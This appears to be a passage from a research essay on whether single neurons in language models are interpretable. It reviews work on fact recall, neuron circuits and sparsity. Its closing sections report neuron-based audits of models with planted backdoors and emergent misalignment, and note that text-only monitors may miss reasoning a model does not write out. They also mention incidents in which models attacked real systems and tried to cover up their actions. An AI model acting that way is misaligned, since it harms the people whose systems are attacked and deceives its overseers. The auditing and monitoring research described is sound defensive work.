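Most of the evidence for drift comes from the whole residual stream, or from features learned from it, while Shone and Dunlap moved the contributions of neurons. A sum can change direction even if each of its terms keeps the same meaning. Suppose one layer adds (1, 0) for a concept, and a later layer adds (0, 1) for the same concept. The concept's total representation turns 45 degrees, from (1, 0) to (1, 1), but neither output vector has changed.

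This could explain a pattern that Henry (2026) reports in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, published on a personal research site. Henry tracks how a concept's direction rotates as the concept forms, and identifies a layer where the rotation stops. In 304 of 442 combinations of a model and a concept, removing the concept where its direction had settled did more damage than removing it where it was easiest to detect. The pattern held in only 44.1% of combinations in Google's Gemma models. Such a rotation would occur if successive layers each added part of a concept in a fixed direction, but it would also occur if the layers really changed coordinates.

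The failures of the logit lens are harder to explain away. If the stream kept the same coordinates all the way to the output, and later layers changed little of what was already there, each J-lens matrix would be close to a multiple of the identity. The logit lens would then work about as well as the J-lens at every depth. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses agree closely only in the last several layers.

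The middle layers might share coordinates that differ from the output's. The J-lens matrices for layers 10 and 20 would then resemble each other but not the identity, and a neuron's output could keep its meaning across most layers even though the logit lens decoded it incorrectly. Belrose and colleagues often observed a sharp change in covariance at the final layer, which would fit this explanation. Alternatively, the coordinates might stay the same while later layers add related concepts. For example, a vector for "spider" could remain while later layers responded to it by adding "eight", and the logit lens would not show that addition.

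How a researcher can find all the neurons that promote "John" depends on which explanation is right. If later layers only add related concepts, the researcher can compare output vectors directly at any depth. If the middle layers have their own coordinates, direct comparison works only among neurons in those layers, and the researcher still needs the J-lens to translate when comparing one of them with a neuron in the last layer.

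## The third objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, and the answer

The third objection is that a model spreads a fact, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, over too many neurons for anyone to remove or correct it easily. Even a complete list of the neurons that promote "basketball" wouldn't explain how the model recalls this fact. Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are spread out, but reply that the neurons involved generally represent related concepts and that the model recalls a fact through several interpretable paths.

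The objection conflates three properties. A fact is localised if few neurons hold it, readable if a person can understand the neurons involved, and editable if changing them changes the fact without much other damage. A fact held by a single neuron could still be unreadable if that neuron also held fifty unrelated facts. If a hundred neurons each added a little of the right answer, the fact would be readable but awkward to edit. Shone and Dunlap concede that facts are rarely localised and argue that they are readable, but neither point establishes that facts are editable.

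Earlier research had raised hopes of finding facts in particular places. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, report that Meng and others traced the lookup of facts to early MLP layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and used this finding to build ROME, an editing method. Chughtai and colleagues' own results, and those of a Google DeepMind team shortly before, complicated this account.

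### From a name to a sport

In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how a language model recalls one kind of fact, down to individual neurons. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model with about 2.8 billion parameters, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. According to the second post, they kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt opened with an example about golf to avoid favouring any of the three sports.

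Attention does part of the work. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head reads from certain earlier tokens and adds the result to the stream at the current one. For Michael Jordan, the steps are as follows:

1. Heads in layers 0 and 1 bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The stream there then contains roughly the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname.
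2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 convert that sum into a representation of the athlete, from which a linear classifier can read "basketball".
3. At the last token of the prompt, "of", several heads in later layers read that representation and raise the logit of "basketball". The most important is head 20 of layer 16, or L16H20.

The researchers checked this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler substitutes. When they replaced the last step with a linear classifier built from the weights of L16H20 and the unembedding, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then also gave the lookup stage only the athlete's name and removed all attention from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy still reached 94% with enough MLP layers, and was 85% when the lookup stopped at layer 6. So the model looks up the sport as soon as it reads the name, before it reaches the question.

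This agrees with Meng and others about where in the text the lookup happens. But Nanda and colleagues couldn't narrow it down to specific neurons, or even to one layer.

### Why the lookup is hard to take apart

The sum of two name vectors is awkward to look things up in. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds a threshold θ, and each name adds a fixed amount s to that input. If the neuron fires on both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then

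s(Michael) + s(Jordan) > θ

s(Tim) + s(Duncan) > θ.

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

[s(Michael) + s(Duncan)] + [s(Tim) + s(Jordan)] > 2θ.

At least one of the two brackets must exceed θ, so the neuron also fires on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, who may not play basketball.

A neuron that computes ReLU(m + j − 1), where m is 1 if the first name is Michael and j is 1 if the surname is Jordan, avoids this because it fires only when both names are present. But the model would need one such neuron for every athlete. The third Google DeepMind post tests a more efficient idea, in which many neurons each recognise several athletes in a single step and output every fact the model has about them.

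Several experiments contradicted it. Cutting the connections between the five MLPs made the model's predictions significantly worse, so later layers build on the results of earlier ones. The researchers also found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could complete. They replaced each neuron's activation on "Jordan" with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. If the same neurons supplied all nine facts, the effects should have been strongly correlated. They were almost uncorrelated, except that the effects on the year of Jordan's NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics were moderately correlated.

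Another test measured how much a neuron responds to the combination of two names, over and above its response to each. Writing f for the neuron's value, the excess is

f(Michael Jordan) − f(other Jordan) − f(Michael other) + f(other other).

The excess is zero for a neuron that adds the names' effects and positive for one that needs both names. Among neurons with a direct effect on the sport, the neuron's own nonlinear step accounted for a median of about 23% of the excess. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier neurons must have combined the names.

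The researchers also considered a two-stage process in which early layers turn each full name into an arbitrary code, as a hash function does, and later layers look the code up. In that case, a classifier should fail to identify the sport from the early layers and then suddenly succeed. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly, although with a marked increase between layers 4 and 5. This rules out the pure version of the idea but leaves a mixed version possible. Nanda later described the project's results as "fairly negative".

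Nanda and colleagues suggest that the problem might be hard in principle because hardly anything about an athlete's name predicts their sport. The model therefore has to memorise which sport goes with each name, and memorising requires no meaningful intermediate steps. This seriously challenges the claim that facts are readable, though looking at neurons' outputs partly answers it. If a neuron adds "baseball" for an arbitrary set of forty players, a person can understand its output even though no description of its inputs is much shorter than the list of players. But the output wouldn't show which players the neuron covers, which someone would need to know to correct a fact about one of them.

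### A readable neuron that the model can do without

One neuron in layer 5 of Pythia was much easier to understand than the lookup as a whole. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, the neuron is more active on the baseball player 89.3% of the time. It acts through attention head L16H20 to raise the logit of "baseball" and lower that of "football".

Replacing this neuron's activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 85%, 75% and 57%. For a typical player, "baseball" therefore remains the most likely answer even with the neuron at zero. The neuron is readable and affects the model's predictions, but the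 fact isn't localised in it.

It isn't entirely clean either, since on Wikipedia text it also fired on "External" in the heading "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of the post suggested that "goal" makes sense for a neuron that counts against American football, since goalkeepers belong to soccer. That explanation is based on what the neuron does to the output, much as Shone and Dunlap recommend, but it doesn't explain "External". Pythia's neurons are also the older kind, without gates, so they may differ from those in the Llama model.

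### Adding up weak evidence

Chughtai and colleagues studied how the model forms its answer at the end of the prompt. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as a landmark's country or a professor's university, and mainly used the same Pythia model. They applied the logit lens to each component's output to measure its direct contribution to the logits.

They found four kinds of contribution to the model's answer for the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read from "Colosseum" and add facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read from "country" and add many countries without favouring Italy. A third group does both. The MLPs at the last token mostly add many countries, also without favouring Italy. The model's wrong answers fit this account, since "Albania" ranked second and "Rome" third.

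A toy version with invented numbers shows how two kinds of weak evidence can produce a clear answer:

| Contribution to the logit | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| From reading "country" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| From reading "Colosseum" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Italy would tie with Rome without the contribution from "country", and with Spain without the one from "Colosseum". In this pattern, which Chughtai and colleagues call additive, several components each support the right answer but differ in what else they support, and their sum is more reliable than any one of them. They speculate that models tend to work this way because several shallow circuits are easier to use than one long chain of steps.

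The heads that read the subject add facts about it even when the prompt is about something else. When the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country, for example, some of them still add "basketball". This does little harm, because the heads that read "country" don't raise the score of "basketball", so it ends up below the correct answer.

This evidence bears only indirectly on the objection about neurons. Chughtai and colleagues worked mostly on attention heads and measured the MLPs as whole layers. They expected individual neurons to add a narrower range of things than a layer does, but they didn't examine any. They also didn't estimate how much each mechanism matters, and they call the boundaries between types of head somewhat arbitrary. Their study is good evidence that recall has several sources, but it doesn't show how many neurons each source involves.

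### Why switching off one neuron seldom changes the answer

Additive recall makes an answer robust. Suppose the rest of the model puts the right answer 4 logits behind a rival, and ten neurons each add 0.8 to its lead. Together they add 8, so the right answer ends up 4 ahead. If no other token matters, ablating these neurons has the following effects:

| Neurons switched off | Lead of the right answer | Its probability | Loss |
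|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 98.2% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 96.1% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 83.2% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| 6 | −0.8 | 31.0% | 1.17 |
| 10 | −4.0 | 1.8% | 4.02 |

The answer changes only after six neurons have been removed. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time and looked only at the answer would conclude that none of them mattered, even though the right answer depends entirely on them. Removing the first neuron more than doubles the loss, which is why the third Google DeepMind post treats loss as a more reliable measure of importance than accuracy.

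The number of neurons that must be switched off to cause an error doesn't depend only on how widely the fact is spread, however. If the rest of the model put the right answer 7.5 logits behind instead of 4, the lead would be only 0.5, and switching off any one neuron would change the answer, although all ten would still contribute equally. A high count can therefore mean that the model is confident. The count also depends on how evenly the neurons contribute. If the right answer were again 4 logits behind, but one neuron added 5 logits and the other nine added a third of a logit each, the total would still be 8, and switching off the large one would change the answer.

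The type of change matters too. Reversing a neuron's contribution from 0.8 to −0.8 reduces support for the right answer twice as much as switching the neuron off, so reversing three neurons would have the same effect as switching off six. Setting the baseball neuron to zero raised the loss more than three times as much as setting it to its average. Later layers in real models can also compensate for a missing component, which would make a fact seem more widely spread than it was during normal recall.

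Additive recall would predict Shone and Dunlap's finding that many neurons usually have to change. But to compare how widely two facts are spread, one would need to know the model's initial lead on each fact as well as the number of neurons that have to change.

### Would other active neurons look related too?

How readable the contributing neurons seem depends on what we compare them with. In a prompt about the Colosseum, many active neurons probably relate to Rome, tourism, buildings or ancient history, whether or not they help the model output "Italy". Suppose a judge finds 17 of 20 contributing neurons related to the fact. That would be impressive if the judge found only 2 of 20 other active neurons related, but not if it were 15.

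The right controls are neurons from the same layers that fire on the same tokens at similar strength but have little effect on the answer. Strength matters because Tigges and colleagues could describe a neuron's behaviour more precisely where it fired more strongly, so strong contributors might be easy to describe for reasons unrelated to recall. More generally, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. They recommend testing every explanation against an explicit alternative.

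The way researchers select neurons can also guarantee the result. If a researcher picks late neurons because they raise the logit of "Italy", the neurons' word lists will tend to include "Italy", since both measurements depend on the same output vectors. The researcher then learns little from finding that the lists relate to the fact. The same finding would be more informative for neurons that contribute indirectly, for instance by adding "Rome" or "ancient" in an earlier layer, because the selection does not require them to have a recognisable theme.

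"Related" is also a loose term. A neuron that adds a dozen country names is as related to the Eiffel Tower's country as to the Colosseum's. A stricter test would hide the prompts and ask a judge to match each set of neurons to one of ten similar facts, such as the countries of ten landmarks. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The judge would do no better than that if the neurons represented only "country", but should do much better if they were specific to the fact.

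Even if every neuron on a list is readable, the list can miss most of a fact. Suppose the neurons in the ten-neuron example were replaced with 20 readable ones that add 0.15 each and 500 obscure ones that add 0.01 each. The total would still be 8, but the readable neurons would supply only 3 of it. Switching off the other 500 would leave the right answer 1 logit behind its rival. Researchers can test whether the readable neurons are enough by keeping only the neurons on the list and checking whether the model still recalls the fact.

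### What a list of neurons leaves out

Neurons are part of the MLPs, so a list of neurons doesn't explain what attention does. Researchers can trace a computation through individual neurons, as Arora and colleagues did in a circuit that maps a city to a capital, but they still have to explain how information moves between tokens.

In the athlete example, neurons at the position of "Jordan" supply "basketball", and attention heads carry it to the end of the prompt. The second Google DeepMind post reports that the five most important heads after L16H20 get much of their effect by reading what L16H20 has already written at the athlete's name. Someone who listed only the neurons active on the last token would miss where the model looks up the sport, while listing only those active on the name would show the sport alongside Jordan's other facts without explaining why the model mentions that one.

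Chughtai and colleagues' results suggest that much of this selection happens by addition. The question raises the logits of all sports, the name raises those of several facts about Jordan, and both raise the logit of "basketball". Neurons could account for part of this, since the MLPs at the last token add many answers of the requested type. But some of the heads that read the name also attend to it more or less strongly depending on the question. A neuron-level explanation would have to include those heads to show why the same neurons at "Jordan" lead to "basketball" after one question and to a country after another.

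### From reading a fact to removing it

Someone who can read the neurons behind a fact knows where to start changing it, but might damage other things. Switching off the neurons that add country names would weaken every answer about countries. Switching off a neuron that contributes to two unrelated facts, like the one that adds "John", could damage both. To remove only the Colosseum's location, they would have to concentrate on neurons specific to the Colosseum and leave the general ones alone, even if the general ones contribute more to the answer.

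In the experiment on nine facts about Michael Jordan, the facts depended on largely different neurons, so it might be possible to change one without affecting the others. But this also makes it harder to remove all of a model's information about a person, since finding the neurons for Jordan's sport would be little help in finding those for his draft year.

A changed answer doesn't prove that an edit removed the old fact either. Suppose a model's neurons add 8 to the logit of "Paris" when someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and an edit adds 12 to "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", but the original 8 is still there, and any later change that weakened the edit could bring "Paris" back. Nanda makes this criticism of ROME in a comment on the Nanda and colleagues post, saying that it inserts louder facts that drown out the old ones. Chughtai and colleagues cite a related finding by Hase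 and others that successfully editing a layer may not be a reliable sign that the fact was there.

Shone and Dunlap's companion post reports the same kind of problem with unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Removal can also fail because a model may store a fact separately in each direction. Chughtai and colleagues note that the circuits they found run one way, from a subject to its attribute. They suggest that this partly explains the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A". If a model has learned both directions, it could still name the Colosseum when asked for a famous ruin in Italy, even after an editor removed every neuron that leads from the Colosseum to Italy.

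## How other studies of neurons bear on the answers

Several other groups published evidence for interpreting single neurons in 2026. Shone and Dunlap count how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, while most of the other groups' headline figures count the neurons behind a behaviour, the jobs a neuron has, or the neurons a model needs on each token. Those figures therefore support Shone and Dunlap's findings less directly than they seem to.

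| Study | Language models | What the researchers count | Answer it bears on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons that control one behaviour | Facts are spread out but readable |
| Cammarata | Mainly Qwen3-32B | Jobs per neuron, for each sign | Neurons rarely mix concepts |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Neurons needed per token, accuracy of descriptions | Neurons rarely mix concepts |
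| inneratom-ai | 23 open models | Neurons needed per token | None directly |

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers who wanted fine-grained circuits had usually built them from learned features because they believed circuits of neurons would be too large.

Arora and colleagues tested this belief on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They scored the model by the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, chose circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and evaluated them on 40 new pairs. To test a circuit, they fixed every neuron outside it at its average activation and measured how much of the score survived:

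faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)].

Here m is the average score, and m(nothing) is the score with every neuron fixed. Completeness is the same fraction when the researchers fix the circuit's neurons and leave all the others alone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model scores 4, the fully fixed model scores 0, the circuit alone scores 3.6, and the model without the circuit scores 0.4. Then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

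In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, gave nearly perfect values on both measures. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller for the same accuracy. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

Much of the improvement came from changing the neuron baseline. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream. A single neuron adds a·w, and w is usually nonzero in all of those coordinates, so one neuron's contribution can look like thousands of small ones. Using the activations of the hidden units instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The "neurons" that had performed worse than learned features were therefore often not neurons in Shone and Dunlap's sense.

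The rest came from a better way to rank neurons. Ablating neurons one by one is slow, so researchers usually estimate their importance from gradients. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take on the given input. A gated neuron needs one more correction because its two inputs multiply each other. With a gate input of 3 and an up value of 2, the activation is about 5.7. Multiplying each input by its gradient then credits 5.7 to each, which adds up to twice the activation, so RelP halves both credits.

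The 200 neurons control a choice between two verb forms, and the model needs far more neurons than that to write the sentence. The score is the difference between the two forms, so it doesn't count a neuron that raises "is" and "are" equally, even if the model would produce no verb without that neuron. Fixing the other neurons at their averages also preserves whatever the texts used to compute those averages have in common.

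A small circuit isn't necessarily readable. Arora and colleagues examined one with 500 nodes and found neurons for plural nouns in several languages and one that fires before forms of "be". Another neuron has negative activations on English plural subjects and, less cleanly, positive ones on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". This fits the idea that a neuron has one meaning per sign. But the automated descriptions of other highly ranked neurons mention chemical production processes or the word "Times". These neurons may have a clear output that a description of their inputs misses, like the neuron that adds "John", or they may be mixtures. Reading their output vectors would help to decide between these explanations.

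### From Dallas to Austin

The most direct support for Shone and Dunlap's claim that facts are spread out but readable comes from Arora and colleagues, who asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the output, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Other researchers had found the same six categories in a different model using cross-layer transcoders.

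They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction in the way expected from their labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. The "state" group never changed the top prediction. On most of 50 questions of this kind, scaling just one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state.

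These experiments show that readable neurons help to produce the answer, but not that the 23 neurons are enough to produce it, because the researchers chose them for their readability and left 234 others out of the explanation. They also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit at many positions. That makes sense for finding what is specific to Dallas, but a full account of the answer would have to include them. Some labels are also imprecise. The "Dallas" group contains a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group contains one for words ending in "un". Someone who didn't already know the answer might have grouped the neurons differently.

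Arora and colleagues themselves say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. This is a practical version of the third objection, and it applies even if every neuron in the circuit has a clear meaning.

### Connections across layers

Other researchers have paid less attention to whether layers share coordinates, but one experiment by Arora and colleagues bears on the question. They took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and estimated how strongly each affects the ones in later layers. Ranking connections by direct effect, which ignores how the MLPs in between respond, gave better circuits than ranking by total effect. With about 100,000 direct connections, faithfulness exceeded 80%.

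Later neurons can therefore use much of what earlier neurons write without an MLP in between translating it, as one would expect if the coordinates stayed roughly the same. This evidence is indirect, because a neuron in layer 25 could learn to use a direction from layer 5 even if the layers between them used that direction for something else.

Shared coordinates also wouldn't make it safe to read circuits straight from the weights. Turner and colleagues study interference weights, which are useless or harmful connections that arise because many components share a narrow residual stream. In the Llama model, more than 370,000 neurons come after layer 5. If their gate vectors pointed in random directions, the best match with a given output vector would have a cosine of about 0.07 by chance, more than four times the typical value. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many connections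 between learned features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Nobody has shown how common this is among Llama's neurons, but a researcher who finds a strong connection in the weights should check that both neurons fire on the same text.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and roughly 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

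This result and the 1% figure have different denominators, so the result may not independently confirm the figure. Cammarata counts poles, while Shone and Dunlap count cases in which a neuron contributes something. Suppose 3% of poles are mixtures. If these fire as often as the others, 3% of contributions come from mixtures. If they fire ten times as often, the share is 24%, and if they fire a tenth as often, it is 0.3%. Also, a pole that Cammarata doesn't understand may not be a mixture, and a pole that responds to two kinds of input may add the same thing for both.

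Cammarata is unusually frank about how rough the 90% figure is. It depends on the layer and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to steam engines and to voyages in general. One has to decide whether these weak responses are extensions of the main concept or separate functions, just as one has to decide whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small. Cammarata included a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

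I would treat the 90% figure as an experienced researcher's impression. It comes from a different model and is consistent with Shone and Dunlap's view that arbitrary mixtures are uncommon, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the true rate of mixed contributions is 1% or 5%.

### Predicting when a neuron fires

Tigges and colleagues provide firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. This kind of model splits each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

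If the loss had been 2.0, it would have risen to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the right token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. This average change is small, but it could also result if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the model gave the remaining one a probability more than 300 times lower. Weak activations could therefore still be essential on a few tokens. More importantly for Shone and Dunlap's answers, the experiment measures how many activations matter, not what they mean.

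Tigges and colleagues studied the separate question of what neurons mean. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its uses into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. But an infrequent function is easy to miss. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one labelled "Tornado".

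AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** Replacing a neuron's strong activations with predicted ones recovered 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most that the procedure could have recovered.
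- **Writing new text.** From a description, a model could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is fairly easy when the comparison passages are random. A description that mentions only "American states" would distinguish a Colorado neuron's passages from most random ones, but not from passages about Utah. Detection is also harder when the neuron rarely fires. If it fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, the neuron will have fired in fewer than 2% of the passages the judge flags, so an auditor searching a large collection would spend most of the time on false alarms.

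The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description, so passing them is better evidence that the descriptions capture something specific. They also support descriptions of a neuron's inputs, while Shone and Dunlap defend only its output. If descriptions of inputs are this good in a modern model, the first objection is weaker than Shone and Dunlap allow for in their answer, at least for strong activations.

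### Larger models need more neurons

The sparsity result came from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, using the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Seventeen were dense models, which use every MLP neuron for each token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the limit, but a larger number of neurons overall.

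| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grows 36-fold while the share needed falls by less than half. At one second per neuron, going through the 286,000 neurons for a single token would take 79 hours.

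Shone and Dunlap also recalculated the Goodfire result. One expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share of neurons that the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if one ranks all the neurons together.

None of this contradicts Shone and Dunlap. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and have each of them add one clear concept. The counts may also be higher than necessary, because ranking by activation ignores the length of the output vector. A neuron with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 5 adds more than one with an activation of 3 and a vector of length 1, but the ranking would discard it first. The counts are also compatible with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, because those neurons control one choice between two verbs.

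The trend does challenge the hope that readable neurons will make large models understandable, because a full account of what a model does on a token would get longer as models grow. Researchers will need to choose a narrow question, as Arora and colleagues did, or find ways to summarise many neurons at once.

### Which texts the researchers used

inneratom-ai also found that, in two mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons seemed unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. The researchers haven't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The problem can't arise in the Llama model,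 which has no router.

testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that conclusions about neurons depend on the prompts and documents used to reach them, a point that applies to all of these studies. The post also argues that explanations matter most in situations nobody has seen before. It suggests repeating Goodfire's experiments on texts including patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, strings that trigger glitches, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also proposes testing whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is more informative than just reading the prompt.

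The 1% figure has the same weakness. If jailbreaks made up one in 1,000 of the sampled texts, the overall rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points even if every contribution on them were mixed. An average over ordinary text therefore doesn't show how often contributions are mixed on unusual text, which is what a safety auditor cares about most. The rate would have to be measured separately for each kind of text.

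### Contrary evidence from image classifiers

The best direct comparisons between neurons and learned directions come from vision, and they mostly favour learned directions. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 481 participants, using two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Some participants were tested only on neurons and others only on directions from a learned dictionary. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the activating ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

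| Experiment | Dictionary | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, matched for subject matter | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, matched for subject matter | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Choosing both sets of images from similar categories fixed a flaw in the usual design. If all the activating images show fish and all the others show monkeys, a participant can answer correctly without noticing the pattern that the unit detects. The matching also made the dictionary's advantage larger. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, an accuracy of 76.2% means they recognised it on about 52% of trials, and 85.1% means they did so on about 70%. The dictionary's directions were also easier to interpret in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend.

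The way Colin and colleagues chose the directions limits what their result shows. For each neuron, they took its 300 strongest images, learned ten directions from the layer's activity on them, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. The result shows that a dictionary can extract a cleaner pattern from the images that activate a neuron, but they leave testing a dictionary fitted to a whole layer to future work.

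*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, using two measures of completeness and a user study. The components were more complete, but part of that advantage may be automatic, because principal components capture the most variance by construction. For example, if two neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the first component captures 90% of the variance, while keeping one neuron's coordinate captures 50%. The user study, which doesn't have this problem, found the components significantly more interpretable.

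AlexNet's neurons match visual concepts much better than random directions do, though not as well as the best learned directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many distinct visual concepts matched single neurons in the network's fifth convolutional layer. After a random rotation of the axes, the number fell by 80%, and larger rotations reduced it more than small ones.

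I doubt that these results are much evidence for or against Shone and Dunlap's main claim. The participants judged only the images that activate a unit and did not see what the unit contributes to later layers. The units also lack the gates used in modern language models.

The vision results probably carry over to language models to some extent as evidence about inputs, and Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings for a small language model agree with them. The vision results also fit poorly with Cammarata's view that better architectures make neurons cleaner. By Colin and colleagues' measure, learned directions were spread over more neurons in ResNet50 than in VGG16, although ResNet50 is newer and more accurate. Two networks are too few to establish a trend. A version of the experiment for language models could show people several words from the readout of a neuron or a learned feature and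 ask which of two new words belongs with them.

### Detection, steering and auditing

For someone who wants to use neurons, how well a basis works may matter more than how pure it is. In Shone and Dunlap's companion post, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, and no one had to label examples or train anything. Those neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than trained classifiers.

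Keyword search is a weak baseline because a text can describe something harmful without using any of the expected words. Neurons seem most useful when someone can describe a harm but has few examples of it. With a good set of labeled examples, training a classifier would make more sense.

The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. This somewhat supports the claim that outputs are clean, since an output vector full of unrelated concepts should also push the model in unwanted directions. But a search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will find some good ones even if the typical neuron is much worse, so we can't infer from this result how clean most neurons are.

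Neurons have a clearer advantage when researchers compare two versions of a model. A neuron keeps its place in the network after finetuning, so an auditor can compare it with the same neuron in the original. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison in models with deliberately planted problems. Some had backdoors, behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. Some had emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour more widely. Others had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also report that finetuning reuses neurons' existing functions, so descriptions written for the original model should remain useful. A problem that arises by itself in a much larger model could be harder to find than a planted one.

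Results like these matter more now that Anthropic has changed its interpretability priorities. Ten days after the two posts were published, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and seven co-authors described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025.

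One of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only a model's text may therefore miss more, which makes it more urgent to monitor internal activity. Trained classifiers currently look like the better choice for harms that a developer can illustrate with many examples. Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate incidents after the fact, including cases where models attacked real systems or tried to cover up what they had done. An investigator often won't have a labelled set of similar incidents, so neurons that already have descriptions would be a reasonable place to start.
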